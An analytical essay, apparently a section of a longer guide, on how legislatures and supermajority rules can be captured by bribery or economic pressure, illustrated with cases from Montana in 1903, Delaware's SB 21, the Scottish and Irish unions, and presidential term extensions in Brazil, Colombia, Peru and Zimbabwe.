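Pathak's *RJD issues notices to 3 of its MPs for violating whip* reports that the party has asked the three to explain themselves within 11 days. The party's next step should help an assessor choose between these accounts. If it condones the votes within the 15 days the law allows, or never asks the Speaker to act, a sale by the leadership becomes more plausible, though the party might also do this to avoid losing three of its four members.

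## Look for economic pressure that needs no payment

Legislators may vote for what a large employer wants even though nobody has paid them and no party leader has told them to. They depend on the employer for jobs and taxes, and expect voters to blame them if these disappear. This influence, called structural power, creates no payment for an investigator to trace, so an estimate of the capture cost that counts only payments leaves it out.

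The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained how economic pressure can work without payment in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private owners decide what to produce, where to build and how many people to employ. A government can forbid some of their choices, but it usually can't order anyone to invest, so it has to offer incentives. Officials who want to be re-elected learn what investors need and tend to provide it before anyone asks.

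In a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*, Lindblom argued that the penalty for ignoring investors is automatic. If a new law makes a factory less profitable, its owner may cancel an extension because it no longer pays. Unemployment rises, and legislators repeal the law or drop the next one like it. This can happen even if the owner doesn't mean to punish legislators and didn't follow the vote.

### Must legislators give investors what they want?

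In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein tested Lindblom's argument with a formal model and concluded that it is false in a static sense. With the right taxes and transfers, private investment can continue under almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners. This matters here because, if Lindblom's argument had no limits, a supermajority rule would be useless against anyone who controlled enough investment.

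One such tax falls on the profits that owners take out but not on those they reinvest. Suppose an owner has a profit of 100, which would earn 10 per cent if reinvested for a year.

| Tax on profits taken out | Owner's gain from taking the money now | Owner's gain from reinvesting and taking it next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 110 |
| 50 per cent in both years | 50 | 55 |
| None now, 50 per cent from next year | 100 | 55 |

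In the second row the owner has half as much to spend, but waiting still adds 10 per cent, so the reason to invest is as strong as before. In the third row the owner takes the money out at once. Przeworski and Wallerstein accept that investment may fall this way while people expect a policy that has not yet taken effect.

That exception matters for constitutions because an amendment may take months to pass two chambers and be ratified. Investors who dislike it can withdraw their money before it takes effect, a risk that doesn't arise with amendments they want.

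The result also assumes that the owner stays. If moving abroad would avoid the tax, the owner's options in the second row also include 110 next year, minus the cost of moving. An owner who can move cheaply therefore has much more power than one who can't.

Swank, in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, used data from 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984 to test this dependence. Low business investment was associated with cuts in corporate taxes, and the cuts were larger in economic crises. This fits Lindblom's account, but governments also cut taxes in a slump because many economists recommend it, so the pattern doesn't prove they were giving way to business.

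Business can also lose, especially when voters are paying attention. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compared disputes over company takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while few voters were paying attention, because legislators and journalists relied on managers' expertise. Managers had much less influence once an issue became prominent and parties competed over it. An assessor should therefore worry more about a technical clause on company law or mineral rights than about an amendment that gets heavy press coverage.

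### One threat can reach every member

Pressure can also be deliberate. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models a policymaker who, without outside pressure, would always choose good policies to be re-elected. When a pressure group can harass the policymaker, good policies survive only in some circumstances. An honest and able leader may therefore adopt a bad policy without receiving anything, and the group may never have to carry out its threat.

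Economic threats have a further advantage over payments, because a buyer has to pay each member separately but a firm can threaten the whole house with one closure. In the house used for the earlier estimates, 50 members support the amendment and the other 50 have reserve prices of 1 to 50. Suppose these reserve prices reflect only the harm the amendment would do to each member, and that the firm will close its plant if the amendment fails. An opponent then prefers the amendment to pass if the closure would harm that member more than the amendment would.

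| Yes votes required, of 100 | Total price of separate payments, with no rival | Loss the closure must cause each member |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 1 |
| 67 | 153 | 17 |
| 75 | 325 | 25 |
| 100 | 1,275 | 50 |

Raising the threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters more than doubles the price of buying votes, but increases by only about half the loss needed to win the vote through economic pressure. If a closure would cost every member 50, no threshold offers protection.

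A threshold does help when the threat is local. If the closure would hurt only ten of the 50 opponents, the amendment can't get more than 60 votes, however severe the closure. A two-thirds rule would stop that firm, but not one whose departure would force national budget cuts, because those would affect every district.

Members who oppose the amendment but expect it to pass anyway can also leave the unpopular vote to others, pleasing voters by voting no and still avoiding the closure. If too many do this, the amendment may fail. A high threshold leaves fewer members free to vote no, which is another reason it works less well against a common threat than against payments.

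A buyer can combine payments with economic pressure. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that use bribes and punishment together. If refusing would cost every opponent 10, the buyer can get the 17 cheapest votes for a two-thirds majority by paying 28 instead of 153. An investigator who found payments of 28 might wrongly conclude that the opponents hardly cared.

Dal Bó and Di Tella suggest making pressure more expensive to apply and giving officeholders larger rewards, so they have more to lose by adopting bad policies. They also think this helps explain why political parties exist. These remedies suit threats of smears or lawsuits better than threats to close a factory, because a member who values office more may give way sooner to a firm that can put thousands of voters out of work. A party that wants to win the next election has the same problem.

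### Montana in 1903

At the start of the twentieth century the Amalgamated Copper Company, which Standard Oil executives controlled, owned most of the big copper mines in Butte, Montana. Its main enemy was a smaller mine owner, Augustus Heinze. Federal law allowed the owner of a claim where a vein reached the surface to follow it under neighbouring claims. Heinze used this law to dig into Amalgamated's mines, and two Butte judges whose election he had paid for ruled in his favour. According to the Montana Historical Society, he had 37 lawyers fighting nearly 100 lawsuits by 1902.

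In October 1903 one of the judges, William Clancy, awarded Heinze a valuable mine and ruled in effect that Amalgamated was an illegal trust. The company could have appealed, but Heinze would have kept removing ore in the meantime. Instead, Amalgamated closed its mines, smelters, railway and lumber mills across the state, though not its newspapers. About 15,000 people were put out of work as winter approached (Jacobsen 1987, *The Battle for Direct Legislation*).

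The company then announced in one of its newspapers that it would reopen if Governor Joseph Toole called a special session of the legislature to pass a law letting cases be moved out of the Butte courts. Thousands of people signed petitions asking him to agree, and on 10 November he called the session for 1 December. The legislators passed the law. Four years earlier another copper magnate, William Clark, had bribed members of the same legislature to win a seat in the US Senate, but the shutdown meant that the company did not need to approach members one at a time.

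Accounts differ on when work resumed. The Montana Historical Society's textbook dates it to the day after the law passed. A newspaper dispatch of 10 November, *Rejoicings in Butte and Work Resumed*, reported that the works would reopen at once, three weeks before the legislature met. The dispatch is probably right, because it matches the company's published offer and an Idaho newspaper quoted in the textbook wrote that the company had needed just three weeks to coerce Montana. If so, legislators voted while the mines were working and the company could close them again. An investigator who checked only the days around the vote would have seen nothing unusual.

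The shutdown mostly gained the company time. The law had a good justification, since nobody should have to plead before a judge whom the other side has put in office. The legislature had also passed a similar law in March 1903 without a shutdown, and only a decision of the state's supreme court had removed it. But Montana's legislature normally met every two years, so without a special session the company would have had to wait until 1905.

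This was an ordinary law, so the case doesn't show a supermajority yielding to economic pressure. Montana did require a two-thirds vote to propose constitutional amendments, and that rule at first worked against the company's opponents. Early in 1903 the Senate had rejected an amendment that would have let voters propose and veto laws. It fell three votes short of two-thirds, although a reported 38 per cent of Montana's voters had signed petitions in favour.

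After the shutdown, every party promised some version of the amendment. Seven of the eleven senators who had voted against it were due for re-election in 1904, and only one returned. The 1905 legislature still argued for weeks about how many signatures a petition should need, and several bills failed, some by two or three votes. Then both houses approved a compromise unanimously, and the voters ratified it in 1906.

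Jacobsen considers it beyond reasonable doubt that the amendment was a response to the shutdown. That seems too strong, because the proposal had come within three votes of passing before the mines closed. But the shutdown gave the proposal an issue that voters cared about, as Culpepper's argument would lead us to expect. Jacobsen also concedes that the new powers didn't reduce the company's basic political and economic power in the state.

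### Delaware in 2025

Delaware's constitution requires two-thirds of all the members of each house to approve changes to its corporation law. More than half of large American companies are incorporated there, though most do their business elsewhere. The state's tax on incorporation provides about a fifth of its general revenue, or closer to a third with related taxes and fees.

In January 2024 a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which decides company disputes, cancelled Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, worth about 56 billion dollars. Musk urged other companies to leave Delaware. Tesla's shareholders voted to move its incorporation to Texas, and Dropbox chose Nevada. By early February 2025, newspapers had reported that Meta was considering a move too.

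Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) was introduced in the legislature on 17 February. The Senate passed it 20 to 0, with 14 votes needed, and the House passed it 32 to 7, with 28 needed. The governor signed it on 25 March. Eight of the 21 senators or 14 of the 41 representatives could have blocked it.

SB 21 protected deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Under a 2024 ruling by the state's supreme court, these deals faced a demanding fairness review unless both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders approved them. The bill made either approval sufficient, except when the shareholder was taking the company private. It also applied to past deals, unless someone had sued by 17 February.

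A lawsuit against the energy company Clearway shows how much the change could help defendants. Clearway had bought a wind-power asset from its controlling shareholder for $117 million. A committee had approved the purchase, but the other shareholders hadn't voted on it. Under the old rule, the defendants could expect a court to review whether the price was fair. Under the new one, the committee's approval could be enough to rule out damages.

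The shareholder who sued argued that the law took away part of the Court of Chancery's power and wiped out existing claims. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*. The ruling settles whether the law is valid but not whether pressure produced it, because neither question before the judges concerned the legislators' reasons.

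Supporters had a serious case that SB 21 was good policy. The State of Delaware (2025) argued in its brief that recent rulings had made the law uncertain and unbalanced, and that the legislature had often corrected the courts, as in 1949, when it overturned judges' interpretation of who could fill new board seats. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026) praises the clearer standards and the limits on burdensome demands for company records. Supporters can also argue that investors pay less for shares in companies with weak protections, so founders have reason to choose a state whose law is fair to both founders and investors. That argument doesn't apply to the retroactive part of SB 21, because people who had already bought shares couldn't pay less for them.

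Opponents called it a "billionaires' bill", and academics questioned whether it was constitutional. Lawyers on both sides had fees at stake, so their opinions on its merits are weak evidence.

The evidence that fear of departures mattered is stronger. Potter Anderson, a law firm that represented the state, writes that officials stressed the need to protect Delaware's position as the leading home of corporations and the revenue it brings. The bill also skipped the usual first step, in which a council of the state bar drafts changes to the corporation law, although the sponsors later accepted some of the council's suggestions.

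The state's brief noted that a bipartisan supermajority had approved SB 21. An assessor should give that fact little weight. A threat to the state's budget worries members of both parties in every district, so we would expect a large bipartisan majority whether members voted out of fear or conviction.

No single company could have caused such fear. Delaware charges even its largest companies at most 250,000 dollars a year in franchise tax, so Meta's departure would have cost the state a negligible part of its budget of about six billion, and a thousand such departures about 4 per cent. The danger was that founders and their lawyers would no longer choose Delaware by default. Musk's part was indirect too. Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State's Business Law* (2026) credits him in its headline, but Tesla had already left and could no longer threaten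 to leave. Its move made other companies' threats easier to believe.

### Four things to measure

An assessor can judge how exposed a legislature is from the firm's share of public revenue and jobs, how quickly it could leave or close, and what could replace it. Montana and Delaware were exposed in nearly opposite ways.

| Measure | Montana, 1903 | Delaware, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | Probably small, because the constitution taxed mines only on the price of the original claim | Between a fifth and a third, for all incorporated companies together |
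| Share of jobs | About 15,000 jobs in a state of about 250,000 people | Small, because most of the companies operate elsewhere |
| Speed of exit | Immediate closure, but the ore couldn't leave | Weeks or months, with no factory to move |
| Substitutes | Nothing that could employ the miners before winter | Few for the state, but Texas and Nevada were ready to receive the companies |

An assessor needs to look at both revenue and jobs, because revenue figures alone would not have shown the danger in Montana, and job figures alone would not have shown it in Delaware. It is also important to count everyone who might follow the first firm out, since each of Delaware's companies looks harmless when measured alone.

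The measures are more useful when the assessor applies them district by district. The assessor can then count the opponents of the amendment who would lose more from the firm's departure than from the amendment. If that number is at least equal to the shortfall in votes, the threshold probably won't stop the firm. In the house of 100 with a two-thirds rule, 17 such opponents would be enough.

Speed matters because the outcome depends on which side can wait longer. Amalgamated also lost money while its mines were closed, but its owners in New York could withstand the losses longer than miners with no wages. A reserve fund, or unemployment insurance that starts quickly, lets legislators hold out longer. Delaware's legislature could have waited to see how many companies left, because they would have gone gradually.

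For substitutes, the assessor should estimate how many months it would take to replace the firm's taxes, jobs or services, and who would supply them in the meantime. Services are easy to overlook because they may appear in the budget as a small contract. A government that runs its hospitals or tax offices on one company's AI systems could depend heavily on a firm that employs almost nobody in the country.

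## Compare with the parliamentary unions of 1707 and 1800

The parliaments of Scotland and Ireland voted to abolish themselves, in 1707 and 1800, at the urging of a richer neighbour with the same monarch. Enough accounts, letters and voting lists survive for an assessor to compare the estimates in earlier sections with real payments. Both parliaments needed only a simple majority, but the recorded votes show how far each union was from a two-thirds majority.

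### Scotland: the threat and the treaty

Early in 1705 the English Parliament passed the Alien Act to make Scotland accept England's choice of heir to Queen Anne. From Christmas Day the act would have banned imports of Scottish cattle, linen and coal, and treated Scots as foreigners in English law, putting their property in England at risk. In September the Scottish Parliament agreed to negotiate a union, and England repealed the penalties before they took effect. As in Montana, the sanction was gone when members voted on what the other side wanted, although they knew England could bring it back.

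The Treaty of Union gave Scots free trade with England and its colonies, and gave Scotland a lump sum called the Equivalent. A Treasury record of 1717 in British History Online's *Treasury Warrants* puts the sum at £398,085 10s. The Equivalent compensated Scotland for the part of its customs and excise that would go towards England's existing debts after the union, so Scottish taxpayers would in effect fund it themselves over the following years.

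More than half of the Equivalent went to shareholders of the Company of Scotland, who had lost their money when its colony at Darien, in Panama, failed. The treaty promised to return their capital with interest. Whether or not that was fair compensation, it gave a well-connected group a reason to want the treaty passed.

Many members of a small party, the Squadrone Volante ("flying squadron"), had lost money at Darien. According to Scottish Archives for Schools' *The Final Vote*, they were promised control of the compensation, and their support was crucial. Macinnes (1989), in *Treaty of Union*, counts 27 Squadrone members, against 106 in the pro-government Court party and 97 in the opposition. The treaty's first article would have failed by 89 to 110 if all 27 had voted against it, but would still have passed by 89 to 83 if they had stayed away.

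### Who received the £20,000

Before the Scottish Parliament's session opened in October 1706, the English Treasury secretly sent £20,000 to Scotland, supposedly to pay overdue salaries. Macinnes finds that £12,325 of it went to the Duke of Queensberry, who represented the Queen in that parliament and had no vote there. Queensberry spent part of this on spies and agents provocateurs. Macinnes thinks Queensberry probably also made unrecorded payments to waverers.

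George Lockhart, an opponent of the union, later published a list of the other recipients. It includes £11 2s for Lord Banff, who voted for the treaty, and £1,000 for the Duke of Atholl, who opposed it.

The explanation about salaries may be partly true, because Scottish officials often went unpaid. In a royal warrant reproduced by British History Online, the Queen agreed to pay officers of state who had received nothing since May 1707. But a government that can choose when to settle a debt can use the payment to influence a vote, so an investigator should ask why the government paid these creditors at that moment and left others waiting.

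### How the Scottish Parliament voted

The Scottish Parliament had a single chamber of about 227 nobles and representatives of shires and towns, who debated the treaty article by article. On 4 November 1706 they approved the first article, on the principle of union, by 116 to 83. The final vote, on 16 January 1707, was 110 to 69, counting the names on the official list reproduced by Scottish Archives for Schools. The same archive's timeline gives 67 votes against, and Macinnes's table gives 89, which is probably a slip.

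Members voted on each article separately, so the votes show which parts of the package were popular. The article on free trade passed by 154 to 19, with 38 more votes in favour than the first article, on union itself, which members had already approved. Some of the extra support may have come from members making the best of a union they had failed to stop, but the gap still suggests that free trade helped persuade them to accept the loss of their parliament.

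Public opposition hardly affected the result. Macinnes counts hostile petitions from 15 of the 33 shires and 21 of the 67 royal burghs, and finds no member who noticeably changed his voting after receiving one. Scottish Archives for Schools quotes Sir John Clerk of Penicuik, who voted for the treaty, as writing that "not even one per cent approved" of what Parliament was doing.

The government's vote fell by six between November and January, but its majority grew because the opposition's vote fell by 14. The opposition had planned a protest and a mass walk-out to force an election. ScotlandsPlaces' *The 1707 Union* says that the opposition's leader, the Duke of Hamilton, refused at the last moment to present the protest, and attributes the missing votes largely to disillusionment with him. Hamilton had large debts and estates in England, so people have long suspected that he sold out, though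 nobody has proved it. A leader who publicly opposes a measure but fails to act when it matters can be worth more to a buyer than several members who openly switch sides.

### Were the Scots bought or convinced?

Writing in the 1960s and 1970s, William Ferguson attributed the 1707 union to bribery and political management. In his 1978 history, P. W. J. Riley put more weight on Scottish nobles' competition for office and on English party politics, and found little principle on any side.

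Christopher Whatley and Derek Patrick answer them in *Persistence, principle and patriotism in the making of the union* (2007). Almost half of the members in 1706–7 had also sat in the parliament that followed the revolution of 1688–9, and most of those supported union. Whatley and Patrick argue that the Squadrone's leading members saw union as protection for the Presbyterian church and a remedy for Scotland's poverty. They accept that management and ambition also played a significant part.

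Macinnes's voting data partly support each side. He finds that 39 members voted consistently for union in more than 20 divisions without any tangible inducement, about a third of the number who approved the first article. But he could identify only inducements that left a record, and some of the 39 may have followed a powerful noble who did benefit.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because a member could want the union and still need some encouragement to stay loyal through 30 recorded divisions. Macinnes thinks the £20,000 served mainly to hold the votes of the Court and the Squadrone. The earlier estimates also suggest that a buyer who fears a counter-offer would pay wavering supporters.

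### Ireland: defeat and recovery

The British government decided on a union with Ireland during the rebellion of 1798. The Irish House of Commons had 300 members, all Protestants, although most of the population was Catholic. PRONI's *The Act of Union* (2025), a leaflet from Northern Ireland's public record office, reports that in the first attempt the government had a majority of one on 22 January 1799 and lost by five votes two days later.

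Its first plan offered nothing to the owners of parliamentary seats. Many Irish boroughs had a handful of voters and a patron who could sell the seats or fill them as he liked. Newcastle, in County Dublin, had 13 electors, none of whom lived there. The union would leave Ireland with 100 members, and the fourth article, in vLex's *Union with Ireland Act 1800*, kept 66 of the 150 constituencies. Patrons of the others would lose valuable property.

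For the second attempt, the government promised £15,000 for each abolished borough's two seats, or £1.26 million for 84 boroughs. Ulster Historical Foundation's *40 Geo. III, c. 34* summarises the act that authorised the payments. Owners received the money however they or their members had voted, including the Marquess of Downshire, a vigorous opponent of the union.

The compensation was still a powerful inducement, because nobody would get it unless the union passed. It offset much of the harm the union would do to an owner, so his reserve price then depended mainly on what he would lose by supporting the union openly.

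The government could also replace a member instead of changing his vote, as it tried to do in Enniscorthy. Ulster Historical Foundation's *County Wexford* records that one family bought control of the borough for £3,000 in 1766. By the time of the union, it belonged to Lord Lismore, who received the £15,000 less £2,700 that went to Robert Cornwall. Cornwall had bought his seat in 1797 and then given it up to make way for a supporter of the union, but the plan backfired.

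Officeholders had their own reasons to cooperate. Sir George Hill, a member of the Irish Parliament and its well-paid clerk, received a pension of £2,265 when the clerk's post disappeared. Library Ireland's *The Union (1799-1800)*, a nationalist history, says that the government dismissed officials who opposed the union. The government also promised supporters peerages, pensions and posts, which was normal practice at the time.

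When Parliament met again in January 1800, the government won the first important division by 138 to 96, according to an old popular history on Historion. On 6 February it won by 158 to 115, according to The Irish Times' *A history of Ireland in 100 objects*.

### The second set of accounts

The offers to owners and officeholders were mostly public, but the government also paid money in secret. Wilkinson's *How Did They Pass the Union?* (1997) used newly found papers to show that ministers had illegally spent British secret service money in Ireland and covered it up. Patrick Geoghegan's *An Act of Power & Corruption?* (History Ireland, 2000) puts the sum at £30,850, sent in five instalments between October 1799 and May 1800. Irish law limited such spending to £5,000 a year, except against treason and rebellion.

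Geoghegan adds £18,000 that the government diverted from the Irish civil list, the fund for the Crown's expenses, and £14,800 in debts that officials were still trying to settle in October 1801. His total is £63,650, and he thinks there may have been more. He believes some of the money kept difficult members content until a legal pension was available. Some may have paid printers and pamphleteers, so the total may include spending other than bribes.

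The diversion from the civil list came to light almost by accident. George III had approved it, but after an illness in 1801 he had forgotten this and suspected embezzlement. Pitt, who had just left office as prime minister, persuaded him that he had given permission, and the Home Office prepared false accounts.

Before these discoveries, G. C. Bolton's *The Passing of the Irish Act of Union* (1966) was the standard history. Bolton thought bribery played at most a minor part, and that borough compensation, patronage and the Catholic question decided the result. The Irish government's secret service accounts, which John Gilbert published in 1893 and which were back in print by 1970, seemed to prove Bolton right, but the illegal payments were in a separate set that nobody had yet found. Accounts that show no bribes are therefore weak evidence against bribery when the payer controls what goes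 into them.

The new evidence changed historians' view of what was legal more than their view of what decided the outcome. Wilkinson says he is not arguing that corruption decided it; ministers broke the law because they dreaded a second defeat. Geoghegan says the secret fund only assisted the campaign, and he names the same main causes as Bolton, along with the genuine arguments for union.

Members of Parliament had a chance to investigate much earlier. In a debate recorded in Hansard (*HC Deb 21 May 1805*), Sir John Newport asked for a committee on Irish secret service spending, citing rumours of improper payments of more than £125,000. Nicholas Vansittart replied that an inquiry was unnecessary because the law already limited the amount. Ministers had broken that limit, but its existence helped to protect them from investigation, and the House rejected Newport's motion by 93 to 67.

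### What each government offered

The offers and threats in both countries fit the four ways of obtaining a vote set out at the start.

| Way of obtaining a vote | Scotland | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Personal benefit | The £20,000, offices | Secret money, peerages, pensions, offices |
| Benefit to constituents or party | Control of the Darien compensation for the Squadrone | An unwritten promise of political rights for Catholics |
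| Benefit in the measure or a linked act | Free trade, the Equivalent, protection for the Church | Compensation for boroughs and offices |
| Pressure | The Alien Act, fear of English troops | Dismissals, fear after the 1798 rebellion |

Lord Cornwallis, who headed the Irish government, warned London that the union would fail if Catholics opposed it, though their support couldn't guarantee its passage. In November 1799 the cabinet authorised him to promise emancipation, which would let Catholics sit in Parliament, if the union depended on it. After the union passed, the King refused to allow emancipation and Pitt resigned. Catholics had to wait for it until 1829, whereas the borough owners, whose compensation was in an act of Parliament, got their money.

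### A price per vote

The Scottish Parliament had not defeated the union in an earlier vote that could serve as a comparison, so nobody can say how many votes the £20,000 changed. The first article would have been defeated if seventeen members had voted no instead of yes. Dividing the £20,000 among them gives about £1,200 each, but this is not a price per vote, because most of the money went to a man who had no vote.

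The Irish votes allow a rough estimate of the price per vote. The government lost by 5 votes in January 1799 and won by 43 in February 1800, a change of 48 in its margin. Converting an opponent changes the margin by two, while adding a supporter changes it by one. The opposition had 115 votes in February 1800, slightly more than when it won, so the government must have gained mainly by bringing in absent members and filling seats with new members. The table therefore divides each sum by 48.

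| Money counted | Total | Per vote gained |
|---|---|---|
| Secret money sent from London by the end of January 1800 | £10,850 | £226 |
| All secret money sent from London | £30,850 | £643 |
| Geoghegan's total for secret spending | £63,650 | £1,326 |
| Borough compensation | £1,260,000 | £26,250 |

The highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, and none of them is the price of a vote. Most of the secret money arrived after the government had its majority, so it can't have created that majority, although the expectation of payment might have. In February 1800 Viscount Castlereagh, the minister managing the union in Dublin, warned London that he would lose supporters if the money stopped. He was asking for more money at the time, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

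Borough compensation went to every owner, including those whose members never changed sides. The calculation also leaves out the cost of legal patronage. Newport told the Commons in 1805 that Ireland's pension list had doubled to £120,000 a year. If that is right, the increase of about £60,000 a year was roughly equal to Geoghegan's entire secret total, although some of the new pensions may have been unrelated to the union.

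Some support cost the government nothing. PRONI says that many members, frightened by the rebellion, looked to Britain for protection, and changed sides once they were convinced that the government would keep bringing the bill back until it passed. Geoghegan, however, thinks ministers privately knew they had only one more chance. A buyer can therefore lower the price by making members believe that resistance is useless, even if it isn't.

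### What a two-thirds rule would have required

Neither union won two-thirds of the votes cast. The table shows how many more opponents the government would have had to convert, or else keep away from the vote, to reach that share.

| Vote | Result | Yes share | Further conversions | Or further absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, first article | 116 to 83 | 58% | 17 | 25 |
| Scotland, final vote | 110 to 69 | 61% | 10 | 14 |
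| Ireland, 6 February 1800 | 158 to 115 | 58% | 24 | 36 |

The Scottish government might have managed this, because the opposition had already lost 14 votes since November and another 14 absences would have been enough. The Irish government would probably have found it much harder. Castlereagh admitted on 27 February that he had little chance of converting opposition members because they were "steady to each other", although he had money, offices and titles to give. If the rule had required two-thirds of all members, each government would have needed 42 more yes votes.

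These figures assume that the sponsors would have acted the same way under a stricter rule. They would more likely have planned for it from the start, by replacing more members or offering better terms, so the gap in votes overstates the protection a stricter rule would have given.

The members also had little to fear from voters. Scotland had only about 4,500 electors even in the early nineteenth century, and its nobles sat without election. A modern legislator who voted to abolish the national parliament would expect to lose the next election, and so would ask for a much larger payment. However, modern legislators do not own their seats, so a sponsor could not compensate them for the loss of that property, which was the largest single payment in Ireland.

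Neither buyer faced a rival with as much to offer, so the sums are a poor guide to a contest in which both sides can pay. Irish ministers heard rumours of an opposition fund of £100,000, more than Geoghegan's total for the government's secret spending. Even if the fund existed, the opposition could not match the peerages, pensions and borough compensation that a government could offer.

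## Compare with amendments that kept presidents in office

Most presidential constitutions limit how long one person can hold office, so a president who wants more time has to amend the constitution or find a way round the limit. These attempts are closer to the cases a modern assessor will meet than the unions of 1707 and 1800 are. Most sponsors needed a supermajority and had to win over elected members while journalists were watching.

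### Brazil, 1997

Fernando Henrique Cardoso became president of Brazil in 1995 under a constitution that barred him from running in the next election. Lifting the ban required the votes of three-fifths of all members of each house in two separate rounds, or 308 of the 513 deputies each time. The deputies passed the amendment by 336 to 17 in January 1997 and by 369 to 111 in February.

In January, about 65 per cent of all deputies voted for the amendment, which passed with 28 votes to spare under a rule that counted every member. The result looks nearly unanimous because about 150 deputies took no part.

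In May the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* published secret recordings of two deputies from Acre, a small state in the Amazon. Ronivon Santiago and João Maia said they had each received 200,000 reais, a little less than US$200,000, for their votes. The recordings also implicated three other deputies and pointed to two state governors as the source of the money, which the governors denied. Santiago and Maia resigned within days, before the house could expel them, and the house later acquitted the other three. The Senate had not finished voting on the amendment when the story broke, but still approved it in early June. No court convicted anyone of buying the votes, and Cardoso won a second term in 1998. He later said that some votes had probably been sold, but that his government had not bought them.

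Governors had their own motive, because the amendment also let them and the country's mayors run again. An assessor who considers only what the president would spend can therefore overlook others who would pay for the same amendment without being asked.

Buying the votes would have cost little compared with the value of a second term. At 200,000 reais each, the 308 votes needed for a three-fifths majority would have cost about 62 million reais, or about 1.4 times the roughly 43 million that Cardoso's campaign declared spending on the 1998 election, which the amendment allowed him to contest. The sponsors needed to buy far fewer than 308 votes because many deputies already supported the change.

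### Colombia, 2004: one vote in a committee

Colombia's Congress can amend the constitution without a supermajority. The text must pass eight debates, four of them in committee, over two sessions, and in the first session a majority of those voting is enough. President Álvaro Uribe's allies used this procedure to let him stand for a second term.

The amendment nearly failed in a 35-member committee of the lower house, which passed it by 18 to 16 on 3 June 2004. Yidis Medina and Teodolindo Avendaño had been expected to oppose it, but Medina voted yes and Avendaño was absent. If both had voted no, it would have lost by 18 to 17. Medina's switch alone was enough to pass it. With Avendaño absent, the sponsors could have won even with one supporter missing.

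Medina said in an interview recorded in 2004 that officials had promised her public jobs for her associates. Colombian television broadcast the interview in 2008, after she complained that the government had not kept its word. The Supreme Court sentenced her that June to almost four years for bribery, and later convicted Avendaño. In 2015 it convicted two former ministers, Sabas Pretelt and Diego Palacio, and a former senior presidential aide, Alberto Velásquez. Uribe denied that his government had bought votes.

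The amendment survived all this. The Constitutional Court had upheld it in 2005, Uribe had won his second term in 2006, and the constitution allowed procedural challenges to an amendment only within a year of its enactment. When the Supreme Court sent Medina's conviction to the Constitutional Court, the judges declined to review the amendment again. In 2010 the Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on allowing a third term, and in 2015 Congress restored the single term.

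A buyer might start with a committee because the same percentage gap is fewer votes in a small body. A sponsor with 17 of 35 committee members is one vote short of a majority. The same share of the full lower house, which had 166 members, would have been 80 or 81 votes, three or four short. If the sponsor already has enough votes on the floor, they need to buy votes only in the committee.

Each committee member can charge more, however, because each vote is pivotal and the member knows it. A rival with money would also remove most of the advantage of buying the committee. The formula for a buyer who must protect a coalition against a counter-offer gives a cost of 1.94 times what the rival would spend for the committee, and twice what the rival would spend for the full house. Uribe's opponents had no ministries or public jobs to offer, so the committee was cheap. An assessor should work out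 how many votes the sponsor lacks at every stage and begin with the stage where that number is smallest, since suspicious payments are most likely there.

### Peru: what Montesinos paid for

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s. He filmed himself handing over bribes and kept written records. *How to Subvert Democracy* (John McMillan and Pablo Zoido, 2004) uses this evidence to compare the bribes. Politicians received up to about US$20,000 a month, and judges typically received somewhat less. The owners of one television channel received about US$1.5 million a month, five times the total for all the opposition politicians.

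McMillan and Zoido attribute the difference to what each seller could do alone. Montesinos needed only a majority in Congress, so if one member asked too much, he could bribe another. But any one popular channel could tell the whole country what was happening, so he needed all of them, like a buyer under a unanimity rule.

They conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. The prices support this only partly, because a channel owner was also much richer than a member of Congress and would have refused a sum that tempted a politician. Events support it better. In September 2000 Canal N, a small cable channel that Montesinos had not bribed, showed him giving US$15,000 to Alberto Kouri, an opposition member who had joined the government's side. Fujimori's presidency ended about ten weeks later.

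Most of these bribes did not buy a constitutional amendment. Fujimori's party had won 52 of the 120 seats in 2000, so Montesinos had to find nine more members for an ordinary majority. The constitution of 1993 allowed two consecutive terms, but in 1996 Congress passed a law that excluded Fujimori's first term from the count because it had begun under the previous constitution. This was an ordinary law, so it did not need the supermajority required for an amendment. Three judges of the Constitutional Tribunal held that the law could not apply to Fujimori, and Congress dismissed them in 1997.

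### Zimbabwe, 2026: gifts in public

President Emmerson Mnangagwa's second and last term was to end in 2028. Constitutional Amendment Bill No. 3 lengthened presidential and parliamentary terms from five years to seven, applied this to those already in office, and gave Parliament the power to elect future presidents. It needed the votes of two-thirds of all members in each house. The National Assembly passed it on 18 June 2026 by 216 votes to 42, with 187 required, according to Reuters' *Zimbabwe lawmakers back legislation extending president's time in power*.

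The governing party, Zanu PF, could not have done this alone. The Constitution Defenders Forum, which campaigned against the bill, counted 181 Zanu PF members in the National Assembly, six fewer than needed (allAfrica's *Constitution Defenders Forum Says Legislators Chose Self-Interest Over Democracy* (2026)). The Senate vote was 75 to 4, with 54 needed. ZimLive's *Senate passes constitutional amendments to extend Mnangagwa’s term* (2026) reports that Zanu PF had 33 senators and could usually rely on 18 traditional leaders and two representatives of people with disabilities. Together they had 53 votes, one fewer than needed.

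Members of the opposition Citizens Coalition for Change (CCC) supplied the rest. After the 2023 election, Sengezo Tshabangu took control of the party's structures with the backing of Zanu PF and the courts, and recalled more than 20 of its legislators. Zanu PF won most of the by-elections, and Tshabangu filled the vacant proportional seats with loyalists. The Forum says that all 35 opposition members who voted yes in the lower house entered Parliament through these recalls, which is hard to reconcile with ZimLive's figures. But even a smaller number would have covered the six-vote gap. As in Ireland before the union, replacing members meant that the sponsors did not have to persuade them.

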